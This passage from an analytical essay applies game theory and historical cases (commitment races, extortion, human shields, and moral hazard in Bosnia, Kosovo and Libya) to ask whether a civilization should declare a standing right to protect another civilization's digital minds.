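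If B can see that A has committed, B must choose between 1 and −10, so it gives way and A gets 3. Suppose instead that neither can see what the other has done, and A thinks the probability that B has already committed is *q*. A's expected value is 3(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 3 − 13*q*, if it commits, and 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 2 − *q*, if it stays flexible. Committing is better for A whenever *q* is below 1/12, about 8.3%.

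Now suppose each side puts the chance that the other will commit at 5%. Committing looks worth 2.35 and staying flexible looks worth 1.95, so both commit and get −10. Each made the right choice given its estimate, which meant risking a catastrophe for an expected gain of 0.4. The estimates were wrong because neither side considered that the other would make the same calculation.

If they did allow for it, they might settle into an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 1/12, so both would commit about once in 144 times. That is much better than certain war, but a standing right applies to every host at once, and a thousand such pairs of civilizations would still fight about seven wars.

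Making war more terrible reduces the temptation to commit but doesn't remove it. If each side would lose 100 in a collision instead of 10, committing would still be the better choice whenever *q* was below 1/102. Caring more about the victims can make the temptation stronger. If getting its way were worth 8 to A instead of 3, and nothing else changed, A would commit at any *q* below 6/17, or about 35%.

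### Commitments that cross in transit

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes a similar case in its 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements (changes to bargaining that leave every side at least as well off). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before finding out that their demands add up to 120%.

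Making the commitments conditional might avoid this, but it would also make them easy to exploit. Each AI would demand 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible demand. The Center points out that an AI might reject this, reasoning that if a rival knew it would drop its demand when faced with a high counter-demand, the rival would simply make one.

Distance makes the delay much longer, since no message travels faster than light. Suppose A and B are 100 light-years apart and A binds itself today. Its latest news of B is 100 years old, and B won't hear of the commitment for another 100 years. If B binds itself within that 200-year window, neither will have seen the other's commitment before making its own. The window would be less than ten years between the Sun and the nearest stars, but about five million years between our galaxy and Andromeda. The window may be longer in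 practice, because a broadcast about an unstoppable fleet doesn't prove that the fleet exists, and inspectors travel more slowly than radio signals.

A long window doesn't always make committing more attractive. If A thinks B has one chance in 2,000 of binding itself in any given year, the chance over 200 years is about 9.5%, which is above 1/12 (about 8.3%), so A does better to stay flexible. At one chance in 4,000 a year, the total is about 5% and A does better to commit. A's decision therefore depends on a tiny difference in its guess about a society it last observed a century ago, and B has to make the same sort of guess about A.

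### Would they be so foolish?

Kokotajlo describes his claims as weakly held, and he doesn't think disastrous commitments are the default outcome. The first objection he answers is that clever agents would see the collision coming and choose better commitments. He replies that agents would gain collectively if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing early, so they may commit before they are clever enough to do it well. A wise civilization could therefore be stuck with a foolish promise, but we can't infer from this how often that would happen. Bad commitments also harm the agents who make them, and Kokotajlo accepts that agents would weigh this harm against the advantage of going first.

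Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could alter its own code to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, and could more easily prove it had done so. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks us to imagine she could have made such threats binding. He adds that some AGIs may be too strong for anyone to punish or may not worry about their reputation, and that people do fight under anarchy. Civilizations with no government above them would be in anarchy by definition.

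Some experimental evidence suggests that people hold back when they can commit in advance. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) studied a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. When only the responder could commit in advance to rejecting low offers, she had the same incentives as a proposer in the ordinary game. Yet responders demanded less for themselves than those proposers did. This is mildly encouraging, but the players were humans in an experiment. Their restraint may come from feelings about fairness that another civilization lacks or doesn't extend to strangers.

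Kokotajlo also considers whether any AGI that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many other hasty arguments that it could never become dangerous. He hopes so, but wouldn't count on it. The hope seems rather weak for civilizations. Recklessness about money or machinery would hurt a civilization early and often, so those that survived would probably have learned to avoid it, but a reckless vow about neighbours might do no harm until the civilization met them.

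### A 2025 attempt to remove the hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the claim that agents must commit in haste. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) The essay is mostly about agents that learn of each other's commitments by simulating one another. Such an agent can take time to think, commit to something fair, and only then look at what the other has done. It has to commit before it looks, and before it has done so much thinking that simulating it would take more computing power than anyone else can spare.

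The essay also proposes softer punishments, so that a small disagreement does only a little damage. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each loss triggers a smaller one until both agents are left with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

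The rule works less well as the combined demands rise further above 100%. If both agents demand 60%, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, the same arithmetic leaves each with 20%. If both demand two-thirds, nothing is left. The essay's answer is that superintelligent agents would guess each other's commitments quite accurately, but this assumes that much of the problem is already solved. In a dispute over mistreated minds, the resource being divided may be the computers on which those minds run, so even a mild punishment could kill the victims.

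Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might sensibly add an exception to its commitment, under which it still gives in to a rival that bound itself without knowing the exception existed. The exception improves the agent's results against such rivals, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become one, because it excludes anyone who was responding to it. But if many agents add the exception, those that bind themselves early, without knowing about it, do well, and the race may return. The author still thought the softer punishments might stop small overlaps from ending in disaster.

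Not looking is also harder for civilizations that can physically reach each other, because A can refuse to read B's messages but can't ignore B's ships.

### Refusing to reward threats

A good decision theory, an account of how a rational agent should choose, might tell agents never to give in. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) examines a popular proposal of this kind, which he links to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and calls the Fair Policy. Under this policy, an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are.

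In the game of Chicken above, B could deter A from committing without resisting very often. Suppose B announces that it will resist a committed A one time in ten. Committing is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 to A, less than the 2 it gets by staying flexible. Any chance of resistance above 1/13 makes committing worse for A than staying flexible. If A knows B's policy and responds to it, A never commits and the two don't fight.

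If A bound itself before hearing of B's policy, war breaks out one time in ten. B's average result is then −0.1, when it could have had 1 by giving way. DiGiovanni also asks why B should expect A to respond to its policy. B doesn't adjust its own policy to A's, because A could then exploit it, and A may reason the same way. The Fair Policy fully solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it and they roughly agree about what is fair. DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents would all converge on one way of bargaining, since the best way depends on whom they expect to meet.

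A standing right makes agreement about fairness especially hard to reach, because each side can see itself as refusing to reward a threat. A sees B's retaliation system as a threat that protects torturers, while B sees A's declaration as an ultimatum from a foreign power. If both follow the advice never to reward threats, they may go to war.

Some people hope that agents will avoid the race by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned certain facts, so a rival can't change its behaviour by presenting it with a commitment. DiGiovanni replies that two such agents would each ignore the other's commitment, so they would be playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. Each would have an incentive to stand firm if it had expected the other to yield. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that agents reconsider their commitments when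 they become aware of possibilities they hadn't conceived of. That could let A drop a promise it made before it had imagined minds like B's. But it wouldn't help when both sides understand the situation and each still wants the other to yield.

Conditional promises can solve some other problems, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by cheating but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Each side can promise to cooperate if the other makes the same promise. This works because both sides are aiming for the same outcome, whereas in Chicken each wants the other to back down.

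DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But he thinks people are too confident that a better decision theory will solve the problem, and that seems right. A policy of refusing to reward threats discourages any rival that notices it, so it probably makes races less common, but it can't undo a commitment the rival has already made.

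### When a declaration prevents the war

In the same game of Chicken, declaring the right could prevent a war. Suppose A has bound itself to fight over torture but hasn't told anyone. B thinks there is a 5% chance that A has done this, so it binds itself to resist, and A's secrecy leads to war. If B had known about A's commitment before making its own, it would have compared a payoff of 1 for giving way with −10 for war, and given way.

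A declaration helps only if hosts learn of it and believe it before they bind themselves. The best time to make it may be before civilizations spread out, while messages take hours instead of centuries. The declaration should also name particular acts instead of "abuse", so that hosts can tell whether it covers what they are about to do.

There are also good reasons to keep the right narrow. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, shows that in one-off bargaining, players who commit demand everything. No player would accept a loss to commit to a share they would get anyway, so any commitment by one side conflicts with any demand by the other for more than its existing share. A modest demand is therefore as dangerous as an extreme one. The result changes if each division becomes the starting point for the next. When players are patient and lose little by committing,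 there are equilibria in which both demand half almost all the time. A rule that will govern many disputes could benefit from precedent in the same way. But the model also has wasteful equilibria, and a conflict in it destroys only what is at stake in one round, whereas a war between civilizations might leave nobody to bargain in the next.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023) assumes that a player's ability to commit comes from what it would lose by conceding, which depends on what the players demand. If that also holds between civilizations, A has another reason to demand an end to only the worst abuses. An order to free every digital mind could threaten B's whole economy and give B a strong reason not to concede.

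A narrow declaration should also limit A. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that a one-sided commitment can lead to better results when it rules out some threats and so encourages others to cooperate. A's promise to leave compliant hosts alone would be a commitment of this kind. To make B believe it, A could use methods from *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States might reassure its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage over them. A could send costly signals of peaceful intent, or make it difficult or impossible for itself to attack. For instance, it might build ships that can disable a single computing site but can't conquer a civilization.

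The declaration will be hard to time. To reach all hosts before they bind themselves, A may have to declare the rule before anyone knows which minds can suffer, and if nobody can revise the rule, any mistake in it becomes permanent. Restricting it to acts that almost everyone already recognizes as torture would reduce that risk. But a society that already plans to torture minds has as much reason to hurry as A does, and it may bind itself first.

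## Can a civilization that cares about foreign minds be blackmailed through them?

So far B has mistreated its digital minds for its own reasons, and A and B have quarrelled over whether it may continue. But once B learns that A cares about those minds, it can also threaten to hurt them to extract concessions from A, such as energy, territory or a promise not to interfere if B acts against a neighbour.

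Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss this danger in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different moral views could reach a very good future through trade. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat lots of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. If Bob refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, he loses resources he could have used to do good, perhaps for other animals. Whatever he chooses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. In ordinary trade, Bob could turn down a bad offer and be no worse off than before.

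In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, with the same resources, Alice can generally gain more leverage by threatening to cause a specific harm than by threatening to withhold something Bob values. Digital minds make such threats easier because B can create new victims whenever it wants.

People with good values could lose heavily even if nobody carried out a threat. They may be less willing than others to make threats, so they would pay ransoms without collecting any. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such people could lose most of their resources this way.

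### What executed threats could cost

Suppose civilizations spend 99% of all resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats in the worst possible way. If good and bad things count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 instead of 100. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

There are several reasons bad things might count for so much. Some moral views give priority to preventing suffering. Others limit how much value good things can add but not how much bad things can subtract. Extreme suffering may also take far fewer resources to produce than any happiness that could make up for it.

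The 1% is only an assumption. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance", and say there is very little public writing on it, partly because people fear that spreading the idea will make threats more common. If bads do weigh this heavily, a standing right that stopped a few threats from being carried out could be worth more than almost anything else A does, and one that caused a few more to be carried out could be a disaster.

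### When a threat pays

Let *G* be what B gains if A gives in, *c* what B loses by carrying out the threat if A refuses, and *q* the probability that A gives in. B's expected gain from making the threat is *qG* − (1 − *q*)*c*, which is positive only when *q* is greater than *c*/(*G* + *c*). For example, if *G* is 10 and *c* is 1, B gains from the threat on average when A gives in more than about 9% of the time. A therefore doesn't have to refuse every time, because B does better not to threaten A if it knows that A gives in less often than this threshold.

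*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. By the formula above, her threat pays if Bob gives in more than a third of the time. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, he would have to give in more than five-sixths of the time. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, by the same author, gives Bob his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it in reply, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 in total, and the threat pays only if he gives in more than 71% of the time.

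The formula assumes that B carries out its threat whenever A refuses. A may doubt this, because by then B has nothing left to gain. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture first given in 1959, lists four ways to overcome such doubts. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

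Refusing most of the time won't protect A if B loses almost nothing by carrying out the threat. Suppose B loses only 0.01 by running some more suffering minds. With *G* still at 10, B gains on average from making the threat if A gives in more than one time in 1,001. Even always refusing may not protect A. If A is one of a thousand neighbours that B can't tell apart, and just one of them always gives in, B still gains on average by threatening any of them.

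Refusal also fails against a spiteful host. If B enjoys hurting the minds, *c* is negative, and B gains from the threat however rarely A gives in. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, make a similar point about governments that pledge never to bargain with hostage-takers. The pledge relies on hostage-takers gaining only from concessions, but a fanatical group may also gain from a failed operation, through publicity or martyrdom.

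Such pledges are also hard to keep. The United States had one, but the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985–86. Israel had one too, but was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974. Sandler and Arce explain why with a model from *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988). A government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostages will be, and if they matter enough to it, it will be worse off keeping the pledge than breaking it. Human hostage-takers have to find and capture people who matter that much, whereas B can keep adding minds until A gives in.

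Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes giving in just rarely enough that B doesn't gain by making threats. Like the Fair Policy, this works only if B knows the policy and responds to it. If B makes threats anyway, then with *G* at 10 and *c* at 1, A refuses more than ten in eleven, and each refusal may lead B to torture the minds that A wanted to protect.

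Something similar has happened with migrants. *Can States Resist Migration Blackmail While Protecting Migrants?* (Sharp, 2025) describes how Belarus encouraged people to travel to the European Union's border in 2021, probably in part to get sanctions lifted. EU governments forced people back and suspended asylum procedures, and monitors have since documented 88 deaths on the border between Poland and Belarus alone. Sharp argues that governments must put protecting the migrants first and resist the blackmail by other means.

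The comparison with Belarus is imperfect because the governments it targeted worried more about migrants arriving than about the migrants' welfare. Kenya is closer to B's position. It repeatedly threatened to close the Dadaab refugee camp and expel its residents, partly to get more money from foreign donors, and it obtained about $300 million through this and other tactics.

### What caring does and what a doctrine adds

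If B knows that A cares about the minds, it can blackmail A even if A has never declared any policy on them. To judge a standing right, we therefore have to ask what declaring it adds.

Reinhard Selten's 1976 game-theoretic model of kidnapping helps to separate the two effects. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends it. Let *W* be the family's loss if the hostage dies, *r* the chance that the police catch the kidnapper, and *X* his loss if they do. Let *a*, between 0 and 1, measure how readily he kills when the family offers too little. Kidnapping is worthwhile for him only if *aW*/(1 + *a*) is greater than *rX*.

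For example, let *a* be 0.5, *W* 30 and *X* 40. The left side is then 10. If the police catch one kidnapper in five, the right side is 8 and kidnapping pays. If they catch three in ten, the right side is 12 and it doesn't. But if the family cared twice as much, the left side would be 20 and kidnapping would pay again. A kidnapper can extract more from a family that cares more, so deterring him takes likelier or harsher punishment. If a civilization cares about foreign minds but can't punish those who hurt them, *W* is large and the right side is zero, so taking those minds hostage pays.

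A standing right is supposed to supply the punishment, but Iqbal and colleagues' extension suggests that killing a hostage may become a kidnapper's rational choice if the police are likelier to catch him after a release than after a killing. B could be in this position, since minds that it releases can testify about what it did. If A's doctrine punishes past abuse as severely after a release as after a deletion, B may prefer to delete them. So A should treat a host that releases its captives much better than one that destroys them.

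By declaring the right, A also shows B how much it cares, which is useful to B if it wants to blackmail A. According to *The Price of a Life*, a study of ransom bargaining, kidnappers release a hostage only when they think they have extracted as much as they can, so the hostage's side must convince them that the money has run out. Unusually large ransoms can lead to more kidnappings and more abuse of hostages. A civilization that has said it will go to war for foreign minds would find it hard to claim that it can't meet a blackmailer's demands.

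A public doctrine can also give B leverage over leaders who care very little about foreign minds. The political scientist Kelly Greenhill studied governments that threaten to send migrants across a border. According to the Belfer Center's page on her book *Weapons of Mass Migration*, liberal democracies are the most likely targets because coercers can exploit their human-rights commitments to impose "hypocrisy costs", the harm a government suffers for visibly betraying its own principles. Tufts Hemispheres' *Book Review* (2026) reports that Greenhill calls this a "normative blowback effect", in which norms meant to protect vulnerable people make those people more attractive as tools of coercion. Greenhill has also said that hypocrisy costs now matter much less in many cases, because many governments are willing to ignore their obligations, but that coercers have relied more on other forms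 of pressure instead. Dropping the doctrine would therefore remove one source of leverage but would not end the blackmail.

The illustrative numbers below show how a declaration's effects could combine. "Cost" is what B expects to lose by carrying out its threat, including any punishment.

| | B's gain if A pays | Cost | Chance of payment needed | B's estimate of that chance | Threat's value to B |
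|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cares but declares nothing | 10 | 1 | 9% | 20% | 1.2 |
| The declaration only makes punishment credible | 10 | 21 | 68% | 20% | −14.8 |
| The declaration only reveals how much A cares | 40 | 1 | 2% | 40% | 15.4 |
| The declaration does both | 40 | 21 | 34% | 40% | 3.4 |

With these numbers, a declaration that does both makes blackmail more attractive than silence did, even though B now expects to be punished. A could reverse this by convincing B that under the doctrine it would punish B instead of paying. If B's estimate of the chance of payment fell from 40% to 30%, the threat would be worth −2.7 to B. A could also punish B for making the threat, whether or not B then hurts anyone, a policy that *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers. But A would need a further penalty for harming the minds, or B would have little reason to spare them after making the threat.

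All of this depends on A's ability to punish B. If B's defences are so strong that an attack would be hopeless, the expected punishment is close to zero, and declaring the right only reveals how much A cares. With such hosts, A would probably do better to say nothing.

### Minds as shields

B can also use the minds to protect itself. It could run its defences on the same machines as its captives, so that A couldn't attack the defences without killing the captives.

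*Human shields* (Humphreys 2026) models rebels who decide what share of their fighters to hide among civilians, and a state that decides whether to attack populated areas. Hiding more fighters there makes an attack more worthwhile. If each side knows the other's preferences, the state attacks only when the hidden share exceeds θ/*k*, where θ measures how much the state minds harming civilians and *k* how reliably an attack kills the hidden fighters. The rebels therefore hide exactly that share, so a state that cares more about civilians faces more human shields. When *k* is 0.8, the rebels hide a quarter of their fighters if θ is 0.2 and half if θ is 0.4.

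No civilians die in this version, because the rebels stop just short of provoking an attack. Deaths occur when the rebels are unsure how much the state cares and hide too many fighters. Being clear about its limits could therefore help A avoid killing minds by mistake, but B would also learn how many shields it needs. Humphreys finds that concern for reputation has a similarly mixed effect, encouraging rebels to hide among civilians but making the state less violent. Unlike the civilians in the model, who are safe if nobody attacks, B's captives would still be in the hands of the host that abuses them.

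*The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs) argues that shielding works only for relatively minor targets, such as an arms depot, where both sides can see that an attack would do disproportionate harm. If B put its captives around a weapon that could destroy A, A might attack anyway. A law against shielding may not prevent it, since using human shields is already a war crime and GCSP's *Addressing the Use of Human Shields* (2019) reports that the practice has become more common.

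### Ransom or purchase?

A policy of never paying would also rule out compensating B for freeing minds that it was mistreating anyway, as Britain compensated slaveholders. In such a case B is offering to give up something it wants for its own reasons, not making a threat, and A's money buys a real improvement. But if B started the abuse, or created the victims, only because A would pay to end it, payment encourages more abuse.

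*Factors of extortion scenarios* draws the line by comparing an agent's action with what it would have done by default, perhaps if it were only pursuing its own goals. A could apply this test by paying B to stop mistreating only those minds it was already mistreating before it learned of A's interest. But B keeps the records and could claim that any abuse was an old custom. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that no legal system has yet drawn this line in a way that excludes every value-destroying threat, which suggests an objective line may be very hard to find.

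B could also use the test against A, because A's declaration is itself a conditional promise to harm B. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people accept retaliation and condemn extortion mainly because most of them are better off where retaliation is possible and extortion isn't. If so, a rule against hurting minds to extract concessions might win wider support than a rule about how hosts treat minds in general, because even a civilization that cares nothing for digital minds has something it wouldn't want a blackmailer to threaten. Some civilizations may prefer to protect themselves with surrogate goals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explains that these redirect threats towards something less harmful if the threatener finds the goals credible. But enforcing a common rule is a burden, and each civilization would rather leave it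 to the others.

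## Does the promise of rescue provoke revolts and massacres?

A declared right could also change the behaviour of the mistreated minds and of anyone who claims to act for them. Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a loss encourages behaviour that makes the loss more likely. A driver with theft insurance may park on a riskier street, and one who has insured a car for more than its resale value may arrange the theft himself. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) that the hope of rescue has led vulnerable groups to start revolts they would otherwise have avoided, and that their governments have responded with massacres. If he is right and the same applies between civilizations, A's promise to protect B's minds could provoke revolts that get them killed.

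### From a promise to a massacre

Governments usually commit genocide or ethnic cleansing in response to an armed challenge. According to one count that Kuperman cites, the victims' group had first challenged the state in at least 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988. By another count, at least 11 of 19 genocides were retaliation for a real or perceived threat. Most persecuted groups don't risk rebelling. In 1995, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic groups were fighting a substantial rebellion.

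If a group expects outside help, revolt looks less dangerous and more likely to succeed, so some groups take up arms. The government then attacks their civilians, and help arrives too late or is too weak to stop the attacks. When outsiders eventually help the rebels win, the victory encourages other groups to revolt. Some rebels are reckless with their people's lives, while others deliberately provoke attacks on their own civilians because they need victims to attract a foreign army. Kuperman stresses in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that none of this excuses the killers.

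Even a weak promise of rescue could provoke a revolt. Suppose, for illustration, that a group values independence at 100, would lose 15 to retaliation, and would win 5% of the time if it fought alone. Revolt is then worth 5 − 15 = −10, so the group does not revolt. Now suppose outsiders intervene with probability *r*, and the rebels always win when they do. Revolt becomes worthwhile once *r* passes about 10.5%. At 20% it is worth 24 − 15 = 9, even though 76% of such revolts will fail.

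Suppose the government gains 30 on average from a massacre if outsiders stay away, but loses 30 if they intervene. A massacre is then worthwhile for it whenever *r* is below 50%. When *r* is between 10.5% and 50%, the promise of rescue provokes a revolt but doesn't deter the massacre. Below that range nobody revolts, and above it the government doesn't massacre anyone.

Bílková (2012), in *Some Caution, Please*, objects that rational rebels should revolt only if they think intervention is more likely than not. The example shows that a much lower probability may be enough, because a small chance of a large prize can outweigh a heavy loss. She also points out that people "in the palaces" often choose the risk while people "in the streets" bear it. In the example, if the leaders bore only a third of the retaliation, any chance of rescue would be enough to make them favour revolt.

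These thresholds don't explain why the two sides fight instead of settling. If both expect outsiders to intervene one time in five, the government could offer the group better terms and avoid a war, as A and B could in the bargaining model. So the argument needs another reason for bargaining to fail. Kuperman suggests that each side may believe what it wants to believe about intervention, that leaders may gain from a war that harms their people, or that the government may want to frighten other minorities. Kydd (2017), in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities*, adds that compromise is especially hard in civil wars because each side fears the other will exploit it later.

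### Bosnia and Kosovo

Kuperman interviewed at least a dozen leaders of the vulnerable group in each place, including the eventual presidents, senior rebel officers and people who had bought weapons. He checked their accounts against press reports from the time and interviews with their political opponents. He wanted to know whether the leaders had failed to foresee retaliation, thought they would suffer anyway, expected to win alone, or counted on intervention.

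When Croatia and Slovenia left Yugoslavia in June 1991, Serb-dominated forces seized about a third of Croatia. Bosnia had more Serbs and fewer weapons, so its Muslim leaders could expect worse if they followed. That summer Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegović, accepted terms for staying in a smaller Yugoslavia, but within days the Muslim leaders renounced them and began secretly acquiring arms. In February and March 1992 the leaders twice accepted and then abandoned a European plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons. In early March the United States and the European Community agreed to recognize an independent Bosnia in April, whether or not it had been divided. Bosnia declared independence, and Serb forces soon held about 70% of it. Around 100,000 people died in the war, most of them Muslims. The 1995 peace settlement resembled the plan the Muslim leaders had abandoned.

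The leaders told Kuperman they had known they couldn't win alone. Omer Behmen, an influential figure in the ruling party, said they had needed to hold out until other countries stepped in. Nearly all of them had believed recognition would bring protection. That would explain why they didn't secede in 1991, when Serb forces were busy in Croatia, and why they did in 1992, months before their own preparations were complete. But the United States had promised them nothing. Its ambassador in Belgrade hoped recognition would deter the Serbs, and Kuperman calls this bluff the biggest blunder of prewar diplomacy.

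Kosovo's Albanians had worse grievances but stayed peaceful for longer. Serbia revoked the province's autonomy in 1989 and removed Albanians from most government jobs. Under Ibrahim Rugova, the Albanians responded with boycotts and set up their own schools and clinics. In late 1997 a militant group, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), began shooting Serbian police repeatedly. One of its founders, Hashim Thaçi, later admitted, "We knew we were endangering civilian lives, too, a great number of lives." An Albanian negotiator said everyone realized that intervention came nearer as more civilians died.

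Serb and Yugoslav forces killed several hundred civilians in 1998. That October they ceased fire and withdrew under an American threat of air strikes, but the KLA used the pause to regroup and attack again. When NATO began bombing in March 1999, Serb and Yugoslav forces expelled 850,000 Albanians within weeks and killed about 10,000. Belgrade gave in after 11 weeks and the refugees returned. The rebels told Kuperman that they had no regrets, because Serbian rule had ended with smaller losses than they had expected. The October ceasefire complicates the arguments of both sides of the debate, because the same threat restrained a government and gave the rebels time to recover.

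### Libya with and without NATO

In 2011 NATO bombed the forces of Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Qaddafi, after an armed uprising against him. In the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013), Kuperman estimates that without NATO the war would have ended in about six weeks, with about 1,000 dead. NATO's help let the retreating rebels attack again. The war went on for another seven months and killed at least 7,000 more people.

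The estimate assumes that Qaddafi would have retaken Benghazi, the last rebel stronghold, without a massacre. Kuperman points out that there had been no bloodbath in the other towns Qaddafi's forces recaptured. In Misurata, only 30 of the 949 people wounded in the first seven weeks were women or children, which suggests that the regime was mainly targeting fighters. But the battle there was still going on, so we can't infer from those figures how the regime would have treated its enemies after winning. Kydd describes the regime as threatening to exterminate the rebels in Benghazi. The New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* calls the intervention "more preventive than reactive". Preventive interventions are hard to judge afterwards because, if they work, there is no massacre to observe.

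Libya is also weaker evidence than Bosnia or Kosovo about the effects of promising rescue. The estimates concern what NATO did after the revolt began, and they don't show that hope of NATO's help started it. Kuperman says that the intervention encouraged Syria's peaceful protesters to take up arms in mid-2011 in hope of similar help, and that the rate of killing there then rose tenfold. He may be right, but we can't tell from the rise alone how much of the killing that hope caused.

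### Did hope of rescue start these wars?

The evidence about motives in Bosnia is mixed. Most leaders told Kuperman that they would still have seceded if they had known how the war would go, but only after arming better and winning more support abroad. He infers that without any hope of intervention they might not have seceded, or might have accepted the cantons first. But they may have wanted independence enough to fight for it, and one faction had feared that the cantons would be a first step towards ethnic cleansing.

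Others question the account of Kosovo. Bílková reports that the political scientist Jon Western thinks it one-sided to blame the KLA for the escalation. Arman Grigorian accepts the facts but thinks NATO wanted a confrontation and chose not to take steps that could have averted one. If so, the promise of help worked as NATO intended. Kuperman's own interviews give this some support. A KLA commander recalled that Western diplomats repeated the official line against rebellion, while intelligence officers were "more realistic". Likewise, A might publish a careful doctrine while its agents quietly encouraged revolts in B.

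Some critics also think that moral hazard is the wrong term, because insurers face it when they can't see how carefully their customers behave. A revolt is easy to see, so outsiders could refuse to help any group that starts one. But they may not keep refusing. A pledge to ignore provoked massacres, like a pledge never to bargain with hostage-takers, is easiest to make before anyone knows the victims. Bílková notes that pictures of suffering civilians can make it impossible for outsiders to stay away, even when the rebels openly meant to provoke the violence.

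We can't safely generalize from two wars chosen because both revolts and massacres occurred. Kosovo's neighbour Macedonia also had a discontented Albanian minority, and some of its members took up arms, hoping the government would overreact and NATO would step in. Neither happened. Bílková thinks this was because the government was more reluctant to use force on its own territory and had close ties with NATO. The Macedonian case supports Kuperman's claim that hope of rescue can encourage revolt, but it shows that a massacre needn't follow. Civil and ethnic violence also declined after 1993, while intervention was becoming more accepted. Many other things changed in those years, but the decline makes it hard to believe that the promise of rescue was causing revolts everywhere.

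The evidence from Darfur, in western Sudan, is just as hard to interpret. In *R2P in Theory and Politics (3)* (African Arguments, 2009), a reviewer thinks that constant talk of armed intervention helped wreck the Abuja peace talks, though he blames the Sudanese government's obstinacy more. Gifkins objects that Darfur is a poor test of the responsibility to protect, because the worst of the conflict came before governments agreed to that principle in 2005. That is a fair point about the 2005 agreement, but the rebels could already have drawn hope of rescue from the intervention in Kosovo.

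Keeping quiet probably did protect some groups from the worst repression. In Kosovo there was no mass killing or expulsion during the years of passive resistance, although people lived as second-class citizens. Most of the Bosnian leaders admitted to Kuperman that they hadn't feared massacre if they stayed in Yugoslavia. Elsewhere, keeping quiet might not have helped. In the two counts that Kuperman cites, up to 14 of 44 episodes and 8 of 19 genocides were not retaliation, and a group facing that kind of attack gains nothing by waiting.

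Even if Kuperman is right about both wars, they are imperfect evidence about a standing right. Bílková describes how the political scientist Timothy Crawford sorts moral hazard by its source: a specific threat, long involvement in one country, an intervention somewhere nearby, or a general norm. A standing right is a general norm, but the Bosnian leaders were reacting to a specific offer of recognition and to the recent rescue of Iraq's Kurds, and the KLA had specific American threats against Serbia and the example of Bosnia. Still, if A enforced its right, it would soon make specific threats and set examples of its own.

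### Formal models and wider data

The design of an intervention may matter more than whether outsiders promise one. Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, model bargaining between a government and a rebel group. If they fail to agree, the government chooses how many atrocities to commit, and a third party then decides whether to intervene. A stronger commitment to intervene lowers the expected level of atrocities if the third party is fairly neutral and the decision makers also face other penalties. Neutrality helps because, with the earlier numbers, if rescuers stop the killing one time in five but never help the rebels win, revolt is worth about 5 − 12 = −7, and the group stays quiet.

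Kydd distinguishes helping rebels from penalizing atrocities. In his model, if outsiders strengthen the rebels regardless of how the government behaves, the government commits more atrocities to compensate and the war lasts longer. Penalizing each atrocity reduces their number, but it also helps the rebels somewhat and encourages them to keep fighting. The benefit is therefore more likely to outweigh the harm when atrocities do little to help the government win.

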